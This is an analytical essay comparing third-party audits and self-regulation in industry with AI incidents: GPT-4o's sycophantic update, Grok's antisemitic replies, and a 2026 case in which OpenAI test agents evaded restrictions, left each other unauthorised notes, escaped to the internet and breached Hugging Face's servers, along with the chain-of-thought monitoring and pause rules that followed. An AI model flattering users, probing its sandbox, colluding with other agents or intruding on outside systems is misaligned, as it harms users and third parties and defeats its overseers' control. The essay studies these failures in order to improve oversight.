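Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to submit an environmental audit every year. The factory chooses a certified private auditor and pays the fee. Auditors can lose their licence for filing a false report, but they also risk losing the client if they report too much pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested whether a different arrangement would produce more honest reports. Before the trial, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all told them that the audits were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one at a textile factory would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the samples.

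The trial covered all 473 eligible small and medium-sized factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, about half of them could not choose their auditor. Instead, the researchers assigned one at random and paid a flat 45,000 rupees an audit from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors whose readings best matched these checks earned 52,500 rupees an audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

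At factories under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed pollution within the legal limit, many of them just below it. The new system made such false passes about 80% less likely. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement came mostly from the incentives rather than from a better choice of auditors.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the factories. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system, mainly because the dirtiest ones had cleaned up their waste water. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. Duflo and her colleagues attribute this pattern to how the regulator punished offenders. An honest audit gave a factory little reason to change unless the regulator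 was likely to act on it. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a factory's utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

The trial's main weakness is that it changed several things at once, so it cannot show which of them mattered. Auditors reported noticeably more pollution when the accuracy bonus began, but the researchers did not randomize the bonus separately. The fall in emissions also depends partly on a few very dirty factories, and limiting the most extreme readings reduces it by up to almost half. Two years may have been too short for factories and auditors to find ways around the new checks.

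The finding about the old system is more certain, and it is a reason to be wary of any law that lets AI developers hire their own auditors. An auditor who depends on a client for future work has the same reason to please it, whatever the client's size. Large companies might still behave differently from small textile factories, and a well-known audit firm has more reputation to lose.

### Random workplace inspections in California

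Government inspectors do not depend on the company for their fees. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of the workplaces that California's safety agency had picked at random for inspection against 409 similar workplaces that had been eligible but not picked.

In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) reported that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no loss of jobs or sales and no damage to credit ratings. With about 400 firms in each group, they could have missed a small loss, but the result suggests that many of the hazards were cheap to remove. If so, some of the injuries were avoidable in the same sense as the failures at Ford and GM.

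The sample limits what the study can show about large companies. It consisted of single-plant firms, according to Harvard's *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries With No Detectable Job Loss* (2012). The owner of such a firm is likely to hear what the inspector found and can often order a repair straight away. At GM, facts about the ignition switch were scattered across separate departments for years. An inspector who visited one department would not necessarily have learned more than the people who worked there.

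### The chemical industry's voluntary code

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Five years later the industry's main US trade association started Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt. It had six codes covering more than 100 management practices, from preventing pollution to planning for emergencies.

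The codes set out what companies had to do but not how much they had to achieve. A company could meet the requirement to reduce waste by using less paper in its offices, according to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). Members assessed their own progress each year in a report signed by the chief executive. The association, whose approach one of its board members described as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", had never expelled a company for falling short.

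King and Lenox studied 3,606 chemical plants between 1987 and 1996 to see whether Responsible Care, the industry's self-regulation programme, reduced emissions. They weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity and adjusted for its size and product type. Companies that joined were dirtier than others in their line of business, and their plants then improved more slowly than those of non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, the gap in improvement was no longer statistically significant. But that result depends on the few companies that joined or left after the programme began, so it could easily miss a real effect. The industry cut its toxic emissions by nearly half over the same period, so members could truthfully report large improvements even if the programme had contributed nothing.

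In a later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to account for companies choosing whether to join the programme. They looked for influences that pushed a company to join without directly affecting pollution at the plant being studied. For example, pressure from regulators in New Jersey might persuade Dow Chemical to join, which would bring in its Louisiana plant too. If that pressure has no other effect in Louisiana, researchers can use it to estimate what membership does there.

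In data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, programme members' plants released 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants owned by non-members. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the difference was equivalent to almost four years of progress. The method fails if pollution controls at one plant affect other plants, for instance because engineers share what they have learned. An earlier draft by the same researchers, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, found that members did no better than non-members, and did worse only in some versions of the calculation. The evidence is fairly strong that the programme did not reduce pollution, but weaker that it made pollution worse.

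The results for accidents are more favourable. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years. They counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital, of which there were 304. Their estimates depend heavily on how they compared the plants. The raw rates come from their slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*

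| Method of comparison | Yearly accidents per 100 plants, members compared with non-members |
|---|---|
| Raw accident rates | 0.47 more |
| Members matched with similar non-members | 0.66 fewer |
| Allowing for companies' reasons for joining | 2.99 fewer |

Members had more accidents in the raw figures, perhaps because more dangerous businesses joined. The estimate in the last row corresponds to a fall of 69%. It relies on a federal rule that made joining cheaper for some companies by forcing them to cut certain air pollutants whether or not they joined. The researchers argue that the equipment for cutting these pollutants has little to do with preventing accidents. That is plausible, but companies under strict pollution rules may also have been more careful in other ways.

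The 69% figure is probably too high. It is significant only at the 10% level, so if the programme had no effect, chance alone would produce a result this strong up to one time in ten. The same method found no significant change in fatal accidents. For accidents that involved leaks, fires, explosions or breaches of rules related to the codes, it found a fall of 5.75 per 100 plants. These were only some of the 304 accidents, yet their estimated fall is larger than the fall for all accidents. That is possible only if other accidents became more common, so the estimates are clearly imprecise. The matched comparison, which implies a fall of roughly 30%, seems a better guide, though it cannot allow for differences between companies that do not appear in the records.

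### Why a code might reduce accidents but not pollution

The programme could have reduced accidents without reducing pollution because a company has different reasons to prevent each. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran point out that an accident costs the company money through insurance and legal claims, and that its workers want to avoid being hurt. Senior managers can do a good deal to prevent accidents just by paying more attention. Responsible Care encouraged this by requiring chief executives to sign the yearly reports and plants to audit their own safety. Executives from leading companies also put pressure on lagging companies at regional meetings.

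Reducing pollution often means buying equipment or redesigning a process. Several of the chemicals were not regulated at the time, so a company that spent this money might get little in return. The code may therefore have reminded companies to do what was already profitable, and had little effect where safety cost more than they would gain. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran have not tested this explanation directly, but it fits both sets of results.

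Self-interest does not always prevent safety failures, as Boeing's misjudgement of MCAS showed. A voluntary code that gets executives to pay attention can help only if someone correctly identifies the danger for them.

The programme may also have protected the industry's reputation. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, by Barnett and King, found that a chemical accident at one company did less harm to others in the industry after the industry set up its own regulatory body. The other companies may have become safer, or membership may just have made them look safer. If they only looked safer, the programme would have weakened one of the pressures on them to improve.

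King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which US nuclear operators inspect one another. The political scientist Joseph Rees credited the institute with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The institute twice gave its findings to the federal nuclear regulator, which Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", and in one case the regulator ordered a plant to shut down. Operators knew what could happen if they ignored their peers, so it is hard to call this an example of relying on companies to act responsibly. The nuclear industry also had few companies and little competition, so self-regulation backed by a regulator may not work as well elsewhere.

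When the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported King and Lenox's criticism, a chemical industry representative replied that a modern management system had replaced the old codes. From 2005, members had to have outside certification. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) compared 1,136 plants owned by members and non-members between 1996 and 2010, and found that certification had no significant effect on the frequency or severity of accidents. Serious accidents are so rare that the study may have missed a modest benefit.

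The chemical industry's certification was quite different from the new audits that succeeded in Gujarat. The Gujarat researchers took away the factories' power to choose and pay their auditors, and arranged for someone else to repeat the measurements. Duflo and colleagues knew of no audit market anywhere in which someone other than the audited company hired the auditor. If chemical companies also hired their own certifiers, the extra check that certification added was not independent.

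### What companies learn from recalls and failures

Another advantage of self-regulation may be that companies learn more from mistakes they admit than from those a regulator forces them to correct. Haunschild and Rhee (2004) found in *The Role of Volition in Organizational Learning* that carmakers learned more from voluntary recalls than from ordered ones. One plausible reason is that a company that accepts it made a mistake will look for the cause, while a company acting under orders may do only what the order requires.

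The researchers could not randomly assign companies to recall cars voluntarily. Carmakers that act without an order may be better run, and if so, ordering fewer recalls would not make the others learn. Recall figures are also an unreliable measure of safety. GM's rose in 2014 because the company was looking harder for defects.

Companies also make some voluntary recalls under outside pressure. Ford, for example, agreed to recall the Pinto only under pressure from NHTSA. Astvansh, Wang and Wei (2022), in *The effects of the news media on a firm's voluntary product recalls*, found that news coverage influenced voluntary recalls for severe defects but did not influence involuntary ones. Some recalls that look like evidence of a responsible company may therefore be partly a response to news coverage. In a review of research on recalls, Astvansh, Antia and Tellis (2024) noted that few studies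 have looked at recalls prompted by regulators and others with power over managers, which makes it hard to say how much companies learn from recalls they are forced to make.

Madsen and Desai (2010) found that organisations that launch rockets and satellites learned more from failed launches than from successful ones, and forgot the lessons of failure more slowly. This is limited support for trusting companies to correct themselves, because a failed launch is very visible and, as University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) observes, hard to conceal. A defective ignition switch, by contrast, can cause crashes for years before the manufacturer recognises them as failures of the same part.

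The statistics also have a problem. Madsen and Desai estimated a launch's chance of failure from the organisation's past successes and failures. Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, applied the standard method for this kind of research to simulated data in which nobody learned anything, and the method still produced strong evidence of learning.

As a simplified example, suppose a rocket maker has two failures in ten launches, purely by chance. If both come at the start, the company seems to have learned from them, because eight successes follow, but if both come at the end, it seems to have become careless. A method that compares each company only with its own average can make this chance timing look like learning.

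Bennett and Snyder then applied improved methods to liver transplant data and found no direct evidence of learning from failure. Their paper won a 2026 award from the journal *Strategy Science*, and the judges, quoted in the Academy of Management's *Strategy Science Best Paper Award 2026*, said the flaw had shaped the conclusions of an entire field. Madsen and Desai could still be right about rocket launches, since Bennett and Snyder studied only transplants. But Madsen and Desai's result is too uncertain to justify relying on a company to learn from its next failure.

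### From common harms to rare disasters

For common harms, these studies support the error assumption more than the responsibility assumption. Factories and employers left pollution and injuries unaddressed until someone outside the company checked. The best evidence for the responsibility assumption is the fall in chemical accidents, though those companies also had to follow government safety rules. The certification study is a reason for caution about the error assumption too, because it suggests that an extra check can make no measurable difference.

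The results are much harder to apply to rare disasters. *Linking OII and RMP*Info Data* (Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues, 2007) linked injury and accident records for 1,086 US chemical facilities from 1996 to 2000 to test whether plants that are good at preventing everyday injuries are also good at preventing major accidents. The study found only weak evidence of a connection. Major accidents were so rare that the researchers had to count deaths, evacuations and costly property damage together, so they could have missed a moderate link.

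The 9% fall in injuries in California is little evidence that similar inspections would prevent an explosion, because a company can reduce personal injuries without controlling its dangerous processes. BP had reduced its rate of personal injuries before an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured more than 170 in March 2005. According to the panel that investigated, BP had taken the lower rate as a sign that its dangerous processes were under control.

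Researchers could not solve this problem just by running a larger trial. Suppose they followed 100 companies for ten years, and each company had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster each year. They would expect one disaster in total. If a new rule halved the risk, the chance of seeing no disasters would rise from about 37% to about 61%. Ten years without a disaster would therefore be very weak evidence that the rule worked.

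The explanation for the chemical industry's results is also a reason to expect less from self-regulation when harms are rare. Elliott and his colleagues note that companies soon save money when everyday injuries fall, while the savings from avoiding a major accident are less certain and may take much longer to appear. A company also cannot lose more than it is worth, so other people would bear most of the cost of a very large disaster.

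The finding about auditors applies better to rare dangers, because an auditor who wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. The remedy is harder to copy. In Gujarat, the engineering colleges could go back to the same outlet pipe a few days later and measure the pollution again. Nobody can measure a disaster that has not happened, so a check on a rare danger has to test the safeguards instead. For example, a second laboratory could have tested the steel in the Navy's submarines.

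## Two faulty chatbot updates, GPT-4o and Grok

In 2019, researchers at OpenAI accidentally trained GPT-2, a small language model by today's standards, to write the worst text it could. People picked the best samples of its writing, and the researchers turned these choices into a score that the training was meant to raise, with a penalty for straying too far from natural language. Then someone reorganised the code and reversed the sign of the score. This alone would usually have produced gibberish, according to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), but the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. The model therefore kept writing fluent text while the training pushed it towards the lowest ratings. The researchers had told the raters to give sexually explicit text very low marks, so the model soon wrote only that kind of text.

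The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when the training had finished. The raters were best placed to see the bad text, but they had no authority to stop the training. The researchers thought that a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which factory workers pull to stop the production line, could have prevented the problem by letting any rater halt the training.

In 2025, OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, each released a faulty update to a chatbot that the public was already using.

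### What OpenAI's tests missed

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used every week. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them whether or not they were right. When a user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea had potential. Another user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, one reply was "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew".

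Most of the evidence about the cause comes from OpenAI itself. In its first post-mortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The programmer Simon Willison called that post "relatively thin". In *2nd May 2025* (2025), he welcomed OpenAI's much fuller follow-up, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

To train an update, OpenAI has the model write answers, rates them with a set of reward signals, and adjusts the model to make highly rated answers more likely. The signals include correctness, safety and popularity with users. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and tried to improve the model's use of memory and fresher data. Each change looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy. It called this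 an early assessment, and outsiders cannot test it without the training data.

OpenAI ran several kinds of check before the launch.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Maths, coding, chat quality and personality | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly misuse by malicious users, plus questions on topics such as suicide and health | High scores |
| User trial | Whether a small group of users liked the new version, and how they used it | They liked it |
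| Expert testers | How the model felt to talk to | Some thought it "felt" slightly off |

None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI explicitly discouraged it in the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, and had researchers studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. Anthropic, a rival developer, built a test for sycophancy in 2022, so OpenAI could have found the problem with little effort.

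The user trial was a poor safeguard against this fault. OpenAI had trained the model partly to win users' approval, and the trial also measured users' approval, so a more flattering model could do better in both training and the trial. This was a common-cause failure, like the Navy's repeated checks of steel certificates that all came from one dishonest laboratory.

Accounts of what the expert testers noticed differ. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more worried about changes in tone and style. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told the reporters that the team had found the update too eager to validate users,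 and three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed the problem but nobody recorded it as a test result. Even so, the employees describe a more specific warning than a feeling that something was slightly off.

OpenAI considered holding the update back because of the testers' doubts, but released it because the trial users had responded well, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". According to four employees, people in the trial were also more likely to come back to ChatGPT every day, which had become an important measure of success for the product team. The facts about GM's ignition switch took years to reach the people who could order a recall, whereas the people deciding on OpenAI's launch heard the warning beforehand but trusted the figures more. The testers' difficulty was similar to that of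 Thiokol's engineers before the Challenger launch, who had a real concern but only weak charts to support it. Under a rule like the Navy's, OpenAI would have had to show that the update was not sycophantic before releasing it.

### The withdrawal and the new launch rules

Users began complaining immediately, and by Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that the update wasn't working as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that a company gives its chatbot, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Unlike carmakers, which have to persuade owners to bring in their cars, OpenAI could replace the faulty model for everyone within a day, so the remedy was clearly affordable.

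But the restored version, from late March, was also sycophantic, though less so than the update it replaced. OpenAI described the restored version's responses as more balanced, while its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose the March version's gains in maths, science and coding.

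OpenAI also promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was a tester's judgement and the user trial looked good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give testers' impressions more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. It also said it would announce small updates and explain their known limitations.

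The first of these rules directly addresses the April mistake, but OpenAI did not say who would have the authority to block a launch. The same managers could therefore weigh the same kind of evidence and decide to go ahead again. The company also expected to keep finding some problems only after release, in line with its broader policy of learning from how people use its products.

Production pressure also continued. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen", according to four employees. He wrote that a newer, safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

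### Later evidence and the lawsuits

OpenAI had earlier warnings. In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at the company, tested how its technology answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and sometimes got disturbing, detailed guidance. She later said that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In March 2025, a month before the faulty update, Altman and other leaders received strange emails from people who thought ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it.

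Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases cannot show what the April update did, because it was available for only a few days and some of the conversations lasted for months. They are better evidence about the longer period in which OpenAI left milder sycophancy in place, though it is still hard to tell how many of these people would have had a crisis anyway.

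In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model, which was less flattering and challenged delusional ideas. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the campaign group Common Sense Media compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations. OpenAI then estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That figure does not measure how many of them the chatbot had harmed, but it shows why a fault that affects a very small share of users can still matter.

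The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They said ChatGPT had discouraged him from telling his family what he intended and had given him instructions for tying a noose. OpenAI acknowledged its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. But in court it argued that the boy's misuse of ChatGPT had caused his actions (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*).

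Fortune (2025) reported that seven more lawsuits followed in November, alleging that OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic and manipulative. If this is true, the company knew about the danger well before the April update.

In February 2026, a San Francisco court brought together twelve cases against OpenAI (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). By July there were about two dozen, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50 (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). On 1 December there were 33 coordinated cases (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). The families were still waiting to learn whether the law could hold OpenAI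 responsible (KQED, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, 2026).

Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI in October 2026. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that the states shared lawyers and that their complaints contain long identical passages, so these are not eight independent investigations. In any case, the number of lawsuits is weak evidence of what OpenAI knew. The company's internal records would be much stronger evidence if a trial made them public.

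### Sixteen hours of Grok

xAI's chatbot, Grok, answers people's posts on X, the social network that Musk also owns. On 8 July 2025 it published antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler, sometimes without any prompting, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". In a reply about an account with the surname Steinberg, it wrote "every damn time, as they say", according to the Daily Dot (2025).

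xAI apologised a few days later in a statement that Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, the company had changed some code that fed into Grok, which accidentally brought back a set of old instructions. Staff experimented with the instructions to find out which ones were responsible, and blamed three. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and a third told it to reply like a human and "keep it engaging". In some cases, xAI found, these lines led Grok to set aside its core values in order to be engaging, and to repeat hate speech from earlier in a thread.

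Small changes to a prompt can have large effects, so even a short change is worth testing before release. Alex Mahadevan, an AI expert at the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, told PolitiFact that "a single sentence can fundamentally change the way these systems respond to people". xAI identified the three lines through experiments within days, and similar experiments before release would probably have taken little effort.

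The update was live for 16 hours, until about 3 pm on 8 July. xAI noticed the bad replies that morning, so the company took at least three hours to switch Grok off. In a statement that day, it credited "the millions of users on X" with helping it to find and correct faults quickly, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025).

Only xAI has given a detailed account of the cause, and it may be incomplete. A few days before the failure, Musk had announced that Grok was significantly improved. The journalist Anthony Ha reported in *‘Improved’ Grok criticizes Democrats and Hollywood’s ‘Jewish executives’* that the new version had claimed that Jewish executives "still dominate leadership" at major film studios. If Grok wrote this before the night of 7 July, the code change cannot explain it. Chee (2025) reported in *Grok Halts Text Posts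 After Going Off The Rails* that xAI had also asked Grok not to shy away from being politically incorrect. The old instructions may have returned by accident, but at least one of them resembled this request, which xAI had made deliberately.

### A promise to review changes

Eight weeks earlier, on 14 May, someone had changed Grok's system prompt, and the chatbot began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about other subjects. xAI said the change was unauthorised and had bypassed its review process, but did not name the person responsible, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). Around the same time, Grok questioned the historical consensus on the Holocaust's death toll, though The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had not said whether the same change was responsible. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change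 when Grok briefly censored certain sources in February.

After the May incident, xAI promised to publish its prompts, stop employees from changing them without a review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock (Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*). In July the harmful instructions came back through a change to the code. A review limited to direct edits to the prompt could have missed them, and so could members of the public reading the published prompts. xAI did not say whether anyone had reviewed or tested the July update, or what its monitoring team had been doing overnight.

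This was the third time since February that xAI had traced a failure to a change in Grok's instructions. After each of the first two, it said an employee had broken the rules. In July it described an ordinary update, which makes weak review a more likely explanation than a single disobedient employee. But there has been no public inquiry like the one at GM, and no xAI employees have given interviews like those OpenAI's staff gave the New York Times, so xAI may have had more checks than its statements suggest.

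On the available evidence, OpenAI overrode a warning from its own review, while xAI seems to have had little review in place. Letting expert testers block a launch might have stopped the GPT-4o update, but it would not have helped with Grok unless xAI first made sure that someone tested each change.

Both companies also depended on users to notice what their own checks had missed. Users noticed the praise of Hitler and the absurd flattery fairly quickly, because anyone could recognise them in a single reply. Relying on users worked less well for the milder sycophancy of OpenAI's March update, which many of them would have found pleasant.

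## OpenAI's missed warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. This failure began during testing, unlike the faulty updates to GPT-4o and Grok, which began with product launches. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that did most of the damage, and only a few of its staff used that model. In the six weeks before the breach, OpenAI employees noticed several times that models were getting around their restrictions, but the company either carried on or stopped only briefly.

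OpenAI was testing the models on ExploitGym, which measures how well they can find and exploit security flaws. The models ran as agents, AI systems that take many steps by themselves to complete a task. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' maximum capabilities. According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

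### What OpenAI staff knew, and when

The timeline below comes mainly from a technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. The "message board" was an internal software service where agents had begun leaving notes for one another without permission.

| Date in 2026 | What people knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | OpenAI continued training its models |
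| 27 June | After an automatic alert, responders traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym test and saw the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 4–6 July | Heavy agent activity crashed the software service, and responders found unauthorised administrator access | OpenAI took the service offline, cancelled credentials, blocked the known flaw and told the software's developer |
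| 7 July | The leaders of the response did not know about the message board | OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI did not know that its agents were inside Hugging Face's systems | The tests continued |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that it had found an intrusion | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | OpenAI stopped the test and told Hugging Face |

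Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and suspected an AI agent, but did not learn whose it was until the following week, according to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*. By then it had contacted the FBI, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports. The two companies traced the intrusion to OpenAI on 20 July by comparing evidence. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found, and OpenAI's server name had appeared in Hugging Face's investigation. OpenAI announced its role the next day.

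OpenAI could have prevented the breach by stopping the test on 27 June, two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. Stopping it would have delayed some research, but much less than the breach did. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company later paused two weeks of training on models it meant to release and put its largest planned training run on hold.

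### Why staff treated each warning as a local fault

The team that saw the message board in May was watching models in training, where odd behavior is common. Models often find unintended ways to score well, such as looking up an answer online, and OpenAI usually patches each trick as it finds it. It also trains some agents to work together. An agent leaving a note for another could therefore have looked like one more quirk for the researchers to fix rather than a matter for the security staff.

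The alert in June also had an innocent explanation. ExploitGym asks models to hack software, so the responders may have thought they had explained the suspicious activity once they traced it to that test. This is a guess, because OpenAI has not published the reasons for the advice to continue. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz complains that the technical report contains essentially none of the employees' reasoning.

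By July the sign of trouble was a crashed service. The responders handled it as an ordinary security incident, finding the flaw, closing it and telling the software's developer. That was competent work, but it closed the route the agents had used without addressing their tendency to look for one. Rebuilding the service also happened to erase the message board, the clearest sign that the agents were working together. Just after midnight GMT on 8 July, agents reached the internet again by another route.

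When Hugging Face announced the intrusion, OpenAI responded as a possible victim. Even the 19 July alert seemed at first to concern only OpenAI's own systems, where the agents had gone on to gain administrator access to a research cluster.

As with GM's ignition switch, people in different parts of the company knew different facts. OpenAI's public summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says that the leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the message board, although another team had seen it in May. But the summary leaves out the alert of 27 June, when OpenAI's own responders had connected the message board, the suspicious network activity and the test. Scattered knowledge explains why the leaders in July knew too little, but the people who gave the advice in June had the main facts and misjudged them.

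OpenAI's two accounts also differ on how serious the mistake was. OpenAI wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the summary it changed "could" to "should". "Should" seems right for the June alert, but the May observation was more ambiguous, and its importance is easier to see in hindsight.

The delay may also have made the models more dangerous. OpenAI was training the research model during the weeks when agents had access to the message board and the internet. It later found that the training had sometimes rewarded models for probing the systems around them, and that this behaviour became more common during one training run. Reporting the problem widely in May might have changed what the model learned, as well as how OpenAI tested it.

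OpenAI called the breach an outlier that required a rare combination of events. But Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* that many security experts believed basic controls could have stopped many of the recent incidents. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that models had improved faster than the company expected, but that it could also make internal changes.

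OpenAI already had monitoring software that checks a model's chain of thought, the working notes it writes before it acts, for signs of misbehaviour. The company used it on many training runs, but not on the tests that led to the breach. OpenAI calculates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. This estimate may be optimistic, because staff improved the software after studying the incident. An alert would have been useless if the people who received it had again decided to let the test run.

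### The rule to pause unless staff can clear an alert

OpenAI's most specific remedy, a rule it announced on 18 August, deals with that decision. Under the rule, as Fortune (2026) described it, the monitoring software should alert the safety, security and research teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the teams cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the training run or test at once.

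The new rule makes uncertainty a reason to stop a test, whereas in June the test continued because nobody saw a strong enough reason to stop it. The time limits also seem short enough to make a difference. The rule allows about an hour between detection and a pause, and the agents at Hugging Face took almost 13 hours to get from their first foothold on a server to administrator-level access, though a future model might move faster.

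The rule still depends on what staff count as a false alarm. The activity on 27 June was real, so on a strict reading they would have had to pause the test. But someone who expected a hacking test to produce suspicious network activity might have cleared the alert within minutes. The rule also applies only to the most severe alerts, so its effect depends on where OpenAI sets the threshold. Frequent false alarms would interrupt expensive research and give the company a reason to raise that threshold.

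A list of events that staff must report to other teams, even when the explanation seems harmless, could reduce this problem. OpenAI is drawing up such a list of escalation triggers, with a set response for each level of severity. It will include attempts to get around restrictions, unauthorised coordination between agents, and attempts to defeat another organisation's security. Both the May observation and the June alert would have qualified.

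OpenAI has also promised to clarify who can pause or end a test, isolate a system, warn other companies and approve a restart. The power to approve a restart may be the most important, because on 7 July OpenAI restarted the tests after repairing the software, without understanding what the agents had been doing. The published plan does not say who will hold any of these powers or what evidence they will need before a restart. As with the launch rules OpenAI adopted after the GPT-4o update, outsiders cannot tell whether the new arrangement would lead to a different decision.

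Some of the remedies depend less on judgement. OpenAI is working on a system that would end a test automatically if the staff it alerts do not respond, and it eventually wants severe problems to trigger an automatic shutdown. It has also added more barriers between its test environments and the internet to try to prevent any single failure from letting an agent out.

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, one new monitoring system needs about 20% more computing power. Despite this, OpenAI made it compulsory for its most capable training runs, but the company could drop the requirement once public attention fades or a rival gets ahead.

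### An outside inquiry on OpenAI's terms

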